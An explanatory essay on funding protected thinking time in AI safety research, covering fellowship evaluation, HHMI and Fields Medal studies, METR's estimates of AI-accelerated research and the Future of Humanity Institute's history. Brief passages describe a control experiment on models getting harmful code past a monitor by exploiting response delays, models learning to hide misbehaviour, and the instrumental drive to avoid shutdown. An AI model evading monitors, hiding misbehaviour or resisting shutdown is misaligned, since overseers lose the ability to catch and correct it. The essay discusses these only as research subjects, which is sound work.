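# Protected Time for Reflection in AI Safety Research: Fellowships, Grants, Shared Spaces, Sabbaticals and Strategy Posts

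## What protected reflective time means and how its results are judged

AI safety research is work "aimed at understanding, preventing, and mitigating risks from AI systems" (Baig, Joren and Benton, *TASTE*, 2026). Its researchers work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies, and most of them have a set problem and a supervisor or funder who expects a result. Since 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, some institutions and donors have also paid people to think about the field's large questions with no set project. They have done this through institutes, fellowships, grants to individuals, shared offices, leave and permanent posts.

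Most work in the field is object-level research, which means work on a specific technical or policy problem, such as an experiment, a proof or a draft rule. One proposal in the TASTE study is typical. When safety teams test whether an AI model could get harmful code past a monitoring system, they give the people who play the attacker a written description of the monitor. An experiment can settle the proposal's two questions: whether a model running inside the system would learn more than the description contains, for instance from response delays, and whether its attacks would then succeed more often.

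Strategic research is work on which problems matter, what order to take them in, and what the field should do about them. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who founded a group to do such work, define it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". Their example is how to divide money and people among threats to humanity's survival, given how large and how near each threat is. They distinguish it from values research, which is about what the goal should be, and from tactics research, which is about one part of an agreed plan, such as how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. They concede that the border between strategy and tactics is gradual. The Future of Humanity Institute called the long-term version macrostrategy, which Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, explains as the search for the considerations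 that decide what is at stake for humanity's future.

Few people do this full time. In *Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi guesses that only dozens work on the AI-related part of the field. By comparison, Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Skill at technical research also doesn't reliably carry over to strategy. Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, writes in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* that audiences trust his views on strategy too much. Experiments often expose his mistakes in research, but a mistaken view about how governments will react to advanced AI can go uncorrected for years. A list of good papers is therefore weak evidence that somebody will make good use of time set aside for strategy.

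### Four protections

Protected reflective time is a stated period of paid time in which a researcher chooses the questions and does not have to produce a fixed output. It is easiest to describe as four separate protections, because a researcher can have any of them without the others.

Choice of topic means that the researcher picks the question and may drop it halfway. Freedom from deliverables means that no paper, report or tool is due by a set date. Secure income is a matter of runway, the length of time for which a researcher's income is already certain. Somebody with complete freedom but three months of runway will spend much of that time writing applications. The last protection is the company of capable colleagues who can spot a mistake and will take the trouble to point it out.

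A programme's advertising is a poor guide to which of these it offers. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, the results page of an AI safety fellowship, promises "space to think deeply" but also gives each fellow "a concrete research problem", so fellows do object-level work with some room for reflection. Researchers can also set aside reflective time that their funder never offered. The Future of Humanity Institute's first large project was a European Union study of human enhancement with contracted outputs, and Sandberg recalls that the staff delivered these while keeping "a protected space" for the questions they cared about.

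Individual cases vary, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Arrangement | Choice of topic | Freedom from deliverables | Secure income | Capable colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered institute | Wide | Partial, if grants demand papers | Years, while funding lasts | Yes |
| Exploratory fellowship | Wide | Mostly | Months to a few years | Yes, a cohort |
| Grant to an individual | Wide, within the proposal | Mostly, with a report at the end | Often a year or less | No |
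| Shared office | No effect | No effect | None | Yes |
| Leave or sabbatical | Depends on the terms | Usually | For a fixed term, if paid | Not by itself |
| Permanent strategy post | Within the employer's needs | Partial | Open-ended | Yes |

A shared office can give an independent researcher (a person who lives on grants and has no employer, supervisor or assigned agenda) the feedback they most often lack, but it doesn't protect their time. 80,000 Hours guesses that working independently is usually not the most effective way to do macrostrategy, because it lacks the feedback and route to influence that a dedicated organisation would provide. Of these arrangements, leaves vary the most. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes its author's leave from a doctorate, taken in January 2022 to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. That leave allowed a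 change of job with the option of returning to the doctorate, and had little to do with open reflection.

### Lasting contribution, isolation and drift

A lasting strategic contribution is a concept, question, forecast or plan that people other than its author adopted and still use at least three years later. People count as using it if they build on the concept, rework the forecast or act on the plan, but not if they only cite it.

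Isolation is the lack of people able and willing to correct a researcher's work or use it. A researcher may well be isolated in a crowded office if everyone there is too polite or too busy to do either, while a few frank correspondents are enough to prevent isolation in a remote village.

Drift means changing direction repeatedly, or working in one direction for a long time, without producing a result that others can use or test. In notes published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a staff member who had spent more than 100 hours on strategy in one month describes how drift begins. The thinker sits confused before an empty document, reads widely with no overall approach, and two weeks later has a long page of notes but is just as confused. Losing two weeks this way does little harm, but two years of it would be drift. A researcher who abandons three ideas in two years and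 publishes a clear reason for dropping each has not drifted, because others can test those reasons.

One hard case for these definitions is a fellow who spends nine months asking what she should work on and decides that it isn't AI safety. She has made no lasting contribution, since nobody else uses her conclusion. She hasn't drifted either, because she changed direction only once and had a reason. Yet a count of careers would record her as a loss. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay traced more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that around 80% of alumni still work in the field, a figure he calls preliminary. She would be among the other 20%. A funder who pays for open inquiry should be able to accept her answer. If she wrote down her reasons and other people changed their plans because of them, the document might eventually count as a lasting contribution.

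An idea can also be influential and wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated when AI might match human abilities. It used the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation training such a system would take, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Its forecast centred on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Scott Alexander finds that date no longer plausible, though he credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and with concepts that are now widely used. In a passage from his review that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, he attributes the error mainly to her assumption that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. He says she came close on spending and the price of computation. *Contra Alexander's half defence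 of bio anchors* is less forgiving, arguing that the computation required was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Even so, it reports, with some doubt, that Daniel Kokotajlo based the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* on her model after replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates.

The report qualifies on that evidence, since other people were working with its structure more than four years later. An assessor should separately record whether it was right, because a wrong forecast that many people planned around may have done damage. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation may put 47% of jobs at risk is, in Sandberg's words, "widely cited (and misunderstood)". Their method counts as a contribution because a later Oxford programme continued the work, but repetition of the misread number does not count.

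Recent work cannot yet meet the three-year condition for a lasting contribution. 80,000 Hours recommends *AI 2027*, *Gradual disempowerment* and *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* as examples of current macrostrategy, but all three are from 2025, so they remain candidates until at least 2028. The condition also biases any comparison made in 2026 towards older institutions, because a fellowship that opened in 2024 cannot yet have any lasting contributions, however good its fellows are.

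### Why results are hard to credit

Even if a contribution is real and old enough to judge, an assessor can't credit the arrangement behind it without knowing what the same person would have done without that arrangement.

Selection is the first obstacle to judging a programme's results. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Żurek's count, and those they accept would often have done well elsewhere. Thomas-Walters (2026), a professional evaluator new to the field, audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Most of these programmes teach skills or supervise set projects, so her audit bears only indirectly on free time for strategy, but nobody has published anything closer. She highlights that 30% of alumni of MATS, a large programme that pairs new researchers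 with mentors, said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS may therefore be reporting its skill at choosing people as the effect of its training.

MATS staff replied that the programme exists mainly to speed people into the field, and that 78% of respondents to its own survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That is some evidence of the programme's effect, but respondents were guessing what would have happened otherwise, and fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey that Thomas-Walters examined.

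Programmes already score their applicants, so she proposes comparing those who just made the cut with those who just missed it, on the assumption that the two groups hardly differ in ability. That assumption seems fair, given the evidence she cites from one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues. The two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The comparison would be less informative about strategic work, because her main outcome is a full-time job in AI safety eighteen months after the decision, and a person can hold such a job for a decade without changing what anyone else thinks is important. Evaluating reflective time would require following people for more than three years and tracing ideas as well as employment. The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford, which paid people to explore, tried its own evaluation methods.

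Attribution is a separate problem because several institutions can claim the same result. In Clay's data, 139 people, or 21.5%, had done more than one of the fellowships, and each programme a person attended can list the same career. These claims may all be true. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, has said that it would not exist without MATS. If a donor's first grant had been equally indispensable, MATS and the donor could each truthfully claim the whole company, and their claims would add up to 200%. Institutions also build on work that predates them. Sandberg calls a 2003 paper by Bostrom foundational to the Future of Humanity Institute's thinking, and Bostrom published it two years before the institute opened.

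Outsiders also can't judge work they never see. A memo that persuades a company to drop a dangerous project may be the best strategic work of its year and leave no public trace, so outsiders can't tell it from a private memo that nobody read. Some evaluations stay private too. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, according to a MATS staff member who replied to Thomas-Walters. ML4Good, which runs training camps, had used its impact assessment only in a funding application, but published it after reading her audit.

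Expert opinion only partly fills these gaps. Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals for experiments, all written by an AI model to a common format. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals without conferring, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion in pairs, but only for judgements in which the rater felt strongly confident. Agreement could easily be lower on strategy than on experiments, since researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, has been good or bad for safety.

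Finally, a few people produce most of the value. An ML4Good organiser who replied to Thomas-Walters expects that the best three participants in a group of 15 will often achieve more than the other twelve combined. A programme's record therefore depends on a few individuals, and chance plays a large part in whether a group includes them.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a programme takes 20 fellows and each has an independent 5% chance of a major contribution. The chance that nobody makes one is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

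0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

With 20 fellows who each have a 5% chance of success, a programme averages one success per cohort but has none 36% of the time. If each fellow's chance is 10%, the figure falls to 0.90^20, or about 12%. An empty cohort is thus about three times as likely from the weaker programme, but one empty cohort is weak grounds for closing a programme. If the two ran side by side for a single cohort, the weaker would match or beat the stronger about 39% of the time. At 5% each, a programme needs 59 fellows before the risk of having no successes falls below one in twenty. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, 30 for ARENA and 60 for MATS. Fellows' results are also not independent, because they share mentors, offices and funding crises. When fellows tend to succeed or fail together, empty cohorts are more common than the formula implies.

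Chance can also make a programme look better than it is. If 17 programmes each had 20 fellows, and each fellow had a 5% chance of making a major contribution, the average would be one major contribution per programme. There would still be about a three in four chance that at least one programme would show three or more, even if all 17 selected and treated their fellows in the same way.

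## The argument for unstructured time and the objections to it

The case for paying people to think without a set project rests on four premises:

1. Researchers neglect important strategic questions because careers reward quick, recognisable output.
2. Some of them would find better questions without that pressure.
3. Funders can pick out those people.
4. The results arrive in time for somebody to use them.

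All four premises have to hold, at least roughly. Money for free inquiry does little good if the recipients would have asked the same questions anyway, or if they finish after the decisions they hoped to inform. The best evidence on the first two premises comes from biology and mathematics, where economists have compared researchers with more and less freedom. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI safety.

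### Careers and the choice of questions

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report, later led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that from 2015 to 2022 most grant decisions in her area relied on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. Nobody had worked out in detail how a given line of research would fit into a plan to prevent AI systems from taking over. That would have taken months of conversations and writing, during which the staff would have given away little money.

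The best objection is that people may neglect these questions because thinking doesn't settle them. Cotra herself raised the argument that the foundation might as well skip the work, since it would still be uncertain afterwards and would still spread its grants across several approaches. She answered that the work changes the details of decisions, and that the details matter. The work let her write an unusually narrow call for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions), which led to $25 million in grants. She concedes that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort.

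Some questions are also neglected for reasons that free time can't fix. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, gave the example of whether AI systems can suffer. Work on that question pays badly, carries little prestige and progresses slowly. A fellowship can fix the pay and perhaps add some prestige, but it doesn't make the question easier.

American biomedical research offers a better test of whether funding terms affect what people work on. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and depended mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds each investigator for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and allows changes of direction. NIH grants are reviewed sooner and have deliverables fixed in advance, and failure is more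 likely to count against a scientist at renewal. The economists weighted the NIH group to resemble the Howard Hughes investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed afterwards.

Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator raised total publications by an estimated 39% and publications in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The investigators were also 35% more likely to publish papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Their research also moved towards new topics.

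The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and points out that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds a narrow elite. Azoulay himself has said it isn't clear how far the model can scale. The institute's selection panels may also have seen promise that past citations didn't show. If so, the study is better evidence that funders can pick promising researchers than that freedom improves their work.

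The finding about review terms carries over to AI safety. A one-year grant with named deliverables looks a lot like the NIH model, and it probably also pushes people towards projects that are unlikely to fail. But strategists, unlike the Howard Hughes investigators, mostly can't use experiments to find out when they are wrong.

### What people do with their freedom

The Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, shows what can happen when researchers are almost completely free of pressure to impress anyone. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) relies on the fact that chance partly decides who wins. The medal goes to two to four people every four years, all of them under 40 or barely past it. Oded Schramm, whom the *New York Times* considered an almost certain winner, missed the 2002 age cutoff by about three weeks.

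They compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders. To find the contenders, they listed mathematicians who had won one of six other major prizes but not the Fields Medal, then kept the half with the most citations per year from the period when they could still have won it. Their basic model was:

papers per year = α × after + β × (after × medallist) + person, calendar-year and age effects

"After" is 1 in the years following the medal or, for contenders, following the last medal they could have won, and 0 before that. "Medallist" is 1 for winners and 0 for contenders. α therefore measures how contenders changed, and β measures how much the medallists' change differed from the contenders'.

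Until age 40, medallists and contenders published at almost the same rate, about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, medallists published between 0.9 and 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, a fall of roughly 20%. About half of this fall came from trying unfamiliar fields, often outside pure mathematics. A medallist's chance of ranking in the top 0.5% of mathematicians by citations per paper in any one year also fell by 15.6 percentage points relative to the contenders.

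Both groups of scientists explored more once they were free to, but the biologists had more big successes and the mathematicians had fewer. One possible reason is that the biologists, as Howard Hughes investigators, still faced a review after five years, while the mathematicians had their medals for life. That would favour long but limited terms over permanent freedom. Two studies can't establish this, though, because the groups also differed in subject, money and fame.

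The Fields result may also undercount what the winners achieved. Borjas and Doran took their citations from an American Mathematical Society database that covers a limited set of journals. David Mumford, who won in 1974, later moved from algebraic geometry to computer vision, and citations of that work in engineering journals may not appear in the database. A strategist's output is even harder to count this way, because one memo can be worth at least as much as four papers if it answers a better question.

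The mathematicians' case applies best to permanent posts for people who are already famous, and less to a 26-year-old on a one-year stipend who has no reputation to rely on and will soon need another job.

Richard Feynman and Richard Hamming both thought that freedom could harm scientists, and both had in mind the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton whose permanent members have no teaching duties. Feynman, who saw the institute in the 1940s, wrote in his 1985 memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* that its members had every opportunity to think but got no ideas. He said they felt guilty and still got none, because they had no contact with experimenters and no students asking them questions. Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that the institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, judging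 by their work before and after they arrived. He thought that people who have done something great become unwilling to work on the small problems that lead to more great work.

Hamming also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short run. But ten years later they didn't quite know which problems were worth working on, while those who put up with interruptions had picked up clues. He admitted he couldn't prove the doors were the cause.

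These are recollections, and neither man counted the people for whom seclusion worked. John von Neumann, for example, built an influential early computer at the Princeton institute. Hamming also made time for reflection, reserving his Friday afternoons for what he called great thoughts. He annoyed colleagues at lunch by asking what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. He did this in a job that kept supplying him with real problems, which suggests that some people might gain more from half a day of reflection a week inside a busy organisation than from two years away from one.

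Feynman's point about experimenters applies especially to AI safety, because AI companies hold much of the best evidence and keep it private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so a strategist working alone would have to reason from what was left.

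Cotra still thinks more people should do speculative work. On the podcast she suggested that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, may be unusually suited to it, because its members tolerate questions that are neither guesswork nor measurable. She thinks some people who went into operations or policy but at heart want to be "a weird truthteller" should consider going back to research. This claim covers only a minority with a particular temperament, but the second premise doesn't depend on a broader one.

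### Picking the people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Fields Medal committee both choose people with a long public record in the kind of work they will go on to do. AI safety funders rarely have such a record to judge, and neither good technical papers nor expert ratings are a reliable substitute. For many grants, Cotra fell back on the foundation's rules of thumb, which are little help in predicting whether someone will ask good questions if left alone.

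Funders could look instead for people whose old opinions have held up. Wiblin opened the interview by listing subjects Cotra had raised on the show two and a half years earlier, including tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously and the risk that models trained not to misbehave would learn to hide their misbehavior. Both had since become mainstream concerns, though he added that she hadn't come up with all the ideas herself. That is a real record, but her best-known forecast was off by decades. Such a record also takes years to build, usually in a job that already allows time for this kind of thinking, so it's of little help in choosing newcomers.

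Another reply is that funders don't have to choose fellows very well. Suppose a fellow costs $150,000 a year for two years, and one fellow in twenty makes a major contribution. Each contribution costs $6 million. If half of them would have happened anyway, each extra one costs $12 million. A foundation that gives away $100 million a year would break even if that contribution made its grants 12% more useful for one year, or 4% more useful for three. These figures are invented, but they show that a programme can be worthwhile even if nineteen fellows in twenty produce nothing important.

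This calculation treats every failure as harmless, but a persuasive mistake can misdirect money and people for years. If harmful contributions of the same size were half as common as helpful ones, the net price would double to $24 million. A funder who can't tell good strategists from bad ones should worry more about those who are persuasive but wrong than about those who produce nothing.

Paying in stages would help with both problems. A funder could offer six months of funding, read what the person wrote, show it to critics and then decide whether to extend the grant. Frequent reviews would bring back the pressure for quick results, so the intervals can't be too short.

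### Whether the results arrive in time

The most serious objection in late 2026 is that there may not be enough time left. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, a composite score across many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

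If progress is twice as fast as before, a two-year fellowship starting in January 2027 would cover as much of it as four years used to. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, in which case the fellowship would cover the equivalent of 2.6 or 6 years. Much of what a fellow learned in the first few months could be out of date by the end.

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the people inside must have sped up much more than the models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) separates progress into two sources, computing power and better methods. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now contribute three times as much to double the total with no extra help from computing power. If they supplied two-thirds, they must contribute 2.5 times as much. Allowing for doubt about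 METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

New methods in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that:

rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

Making methods improve two to three times as fast through labour alone takes four to nine times as much effective labour, the square of the speed-up. Because each further improvement is harder to find, Cotra raises her estimate for today to about ten times, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. If the speed-up feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the 2025 podcast interview, she expected AI to outdo the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s.

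The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew the same lesson in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing, "We are running out of time." RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself. He allowed that the estimates might be wrong, progress might hit a bottleneck, or the companies might choose to stop. He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A fellow who had based a two-year plan on that forecast would have had to redo it within months.

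Funders have good reasons not to plan around the fastest forecast alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. But it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so funders can't dismiss the fast forecasts either.

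Cotra told 80,000 Hours that once AI has largely automated AI research, systems that nobody can control might by default follow twelve months later, and that in that period people should favour very short-term work over anything with a long lead time. She also expects human researchers to compete with AIs for grants. When she spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries, and she thought that within a few years much of it might be better spent on computing time for AIs doing the same work.

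One reply is that strategic mistakes do more harm when events move fast, because there is less time to notice and correct them. The leading AI companies all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. Cotra thinks the most likely reason for this plan to fail is that the companies won't put enough of their AI labour into it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign 100 to safety. Experiments on models won't settle how large the share should be, who would check it or what would count as safety work. Agreement also takes time to build, and Cotra says it takes years before people think of using an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China.

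This is a good argument for strategic research but a weaker one for unstructured time. Once somebody has stated those questions, a funder can commission answers with a three-month deadline. Open inquiry is most useful for finding questions that nobody has thought to commission work on, and researchers can follow up fewer of those when time is short.

Another reply is that AI will take over object-level work sooner than judgement about goals, so people should concentrate on that judgement while they still have an advantage in it. Cotra has noticed that AI greatly sped up the work of her friends in machine-learning research, including safety research, but helped much less with her own mix of speculative thinking and grant decisions. She expects AI to do best where success is visible quickly, as when code runs or fails, and worries that it will lag in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy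 design. She advises people to specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at when it matters.

Her observation is from 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. She also gave a reason to doubt that strategy is safe from automation. People can reward a model for policy papers that look good to them, which is enough to train it to write papers people like. Those papers might still be wrong, so someone would have to judge them. Human strategists may then work more as critics than as authors, which doesn't require two years of solitude.

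The deadline is partly a political choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2027*, has since proposed Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise as replacing the race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. If governments adopted something like it, slow thinking would regain most of its value.

A funder who isn't sure which future to expect can account for the time objection by discounting the value of late results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anything finished after 2027 will come too late. If a two-year fellowship starts in January 2027 and produces results only at the end, its expected value falls by half, and the price of an extra major contribution in the earlier example rises from $12 million to $24 million. A six-month fellowship starting at the same time avoids the discount, but six months may not be long enough to find a question worth asking.

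## The Future of Humanity Institute as a sheltered institute

Nick Bostrom spent about five years on *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the dangers of advanced AI widely known. It began as one chapter of a different book, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, gave him the freedom to change his plan.

Most of what outsiders know about the institute comes from people who worked there. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, wrote its final report. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) is a journalist's account based largely on interviews with former staff. A shorter version, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that discloses funding from the institute's largest donor. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a brief general statement, so its side of the quarrel is mostly untold.

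### How the shelter worked

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for the institute's first three years. Bostrom told Ough that he thought of his researchers as jewels and wanted to build a setting where they could work "with the smallest possible number of distractions". They had no teaching duties, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic way.

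In the early years that pressure was still strong. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it had to satisfy its funders and the academics on its appointment panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have been done more to meet the terms of grants than to further the institute's own aims. The institute had first done contract work while setting some time aside under ENHANCE, an EU study of human enhancement in which the Oxford team worked on improving mental abilities.

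Staff met mostly to discuss ideas or present research, and rarely to plan. They often met at the whiteboards around the main room, where the more interesting notes stayed up for weeks. The institute tolerated eccentrics and valued insight and curiosity more than credentials.

The institute had both of the habits that Hamming contrasted, working with the door closed and working with it open. Bostrom worked alone and late into the night. Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years. But more than a dozen of his staff regularly ate lunch in a kitchen built for six, and Sandberg often did not reach his office because someone had pulled him into a conversation.

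Job security was the weakest of the four protections. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, the institute hired people for two or three years at a time. Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of them. The short terms let Bostrom take risks on unusual candidates and gave each researcher a kind of review, similar to the one Howard Hughes investigators face after five years, but sooner. Sandberg thinks they also favored people who loved the work over careerists. They probably also deterred people with children or a permanent post elsewhere, who may love the work just as much. An institute that could dismiss people in the ordinary way would have less reason to keep everyone on short contracts.

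The 30% figure should worry any funder who hopes to pick good strategists in advance. Bostrom and his colleagues knew the field as well as anyone, yet they chose to keep only about three in ten of the people they hired, though some of the other posts may have ended because the money ran out.

### The money and its conditions

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
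| The same school | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Risks from shared insurance models |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76m | Gifts |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, with part tied to hiring |

According to Sandberg, Martin's school provided 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016, and Amlin and private donors provided 20% each. Together, these contributions came to a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year. This total excludes some project grants, including $1.8 million that institute researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity.

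The lack of unrestricted money was self-reinforcing. According to a comment quoted in the final report, the institute had to chase academic grants, which forced it to do less relevant work, which might then put off the private donors who could have freed it from those grants. The Amlin project is a fair example. Insurers relied on the same few catastrophe models, and the company wanted to know whether an error in one of them could bring down many firms at once. The collaboration produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015, but the project was never a natural fit for the institute, which handed the research on to another Oxford group.

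*Anders Sandberg*, a University of Oxford staff page, lists the posts that supported one researcher during these years. He worked on the ENHANCE project from 2006 to 2007, then held a James Martin fellowship, and from 2013 was also senior researcher on the Amlin project. He had support for a long time, but it came from several separate posts, some of which required project work.

The 2018 grant was supposed to end all this. Its terms were narrower than Sandberg suggests when he describes the money as unrestricted. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the donor's page on the grant, gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on hiring. The largest parts were for the Research Scholars Programme, biosecurity and AI governance. The university's announcement, Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), mentions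 £6 million up front and further funds set aside for recruiting staff.

If spent in full, the grant would have provided about as much each year as the institute's main sources had supplied in the previous eleven years. To spend it, the institute had to hire through the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for this and later stopped hiring altogether, so much of the money went unspent. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. The institute's experience suggests that donors should also ask who must approve new hires.

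Open Philanthropy kept trying to support the institute, recommending another $3.1 million over two years for its early-career programmes in 2021. At some point it also recommended $400,000 for the institute's administration, and routed that money through a charity instead of the university.

### How one chapter became *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival. The chapter on AI soon grew too large, because the problem of machines that could improve themselves was much deeper than he had expected. He set the book aside to work on that chapter.

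An early manuscript of his book on superintelligence circulated among participants in the institute's first AI conference in January 2011. A study group in the office discussed the work in progress, and its members also wrote their own papers. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Martin's school renewed its support with a broad brief to study long-range technological change and its effects on society, and the book fell well within it.

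Much of the argument depends on two ideas from this period. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Together they imply that a capable system could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. Bostrom's standard example, which he published before the institute opened, is a machine told to increase a factory's paperclip output that ends up converting the Earth into paperclip factories.

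The book appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Musk soon gave money that Ough calls the first major funding for technical AI safety. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Institute staff took part in the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI safety, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee that October.

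The theses easily meet the three-year condition for a lasting contribution, but the institute doesn't deserve all the credit for them. Sandberg says only that it "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", much of which was then outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had corresponded with Bostrom for years, was also warning about AI. The book stated these arguments carefully and associated them with Oxford.

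It is harder to say whether the book did good. Ough suggests that executives such as Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly, in which case the book may have helped start the race Bostrom warned about. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on global catastrophic risk, told Ough that paperclip-style forecasts looked outdated because AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over. Baum thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake and said that AI might still develop into a single dominant system.

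### Drexler's alternative and the governance team

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had already made an argument close to Baum's. He joined the institute in 2011 and published *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019. He pointed out that many tasks don't require a machine with goals of its own. Companies tend to build products that do particular jobs, and a large enough collection of such products, including ones that help to develop new products, could do everything people want from a superintelligence. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. It would avoid some of the risks of a single goal-directed agent, but people could still misuse the services.

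Sandberg calls the report influential and says it anticipated much of what followed the arrival of large language models, though as Drexler's colleague he isn't a neutral judge. Companies have since put great effort into building agents too, and the distinction between agents and services has aged better than the idea that people would have little need for agents. *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, a 2024 proposal for a successor in Berkeley, lists comprehensive AI services among the institute's concepts that its author uses frequently, along with the arguments of *Superintelligence*. Drexler had eight years between joining and publishing, and he used some of them to dispute the assumptions of his director's most famous book, which few employers would have paid him to do.

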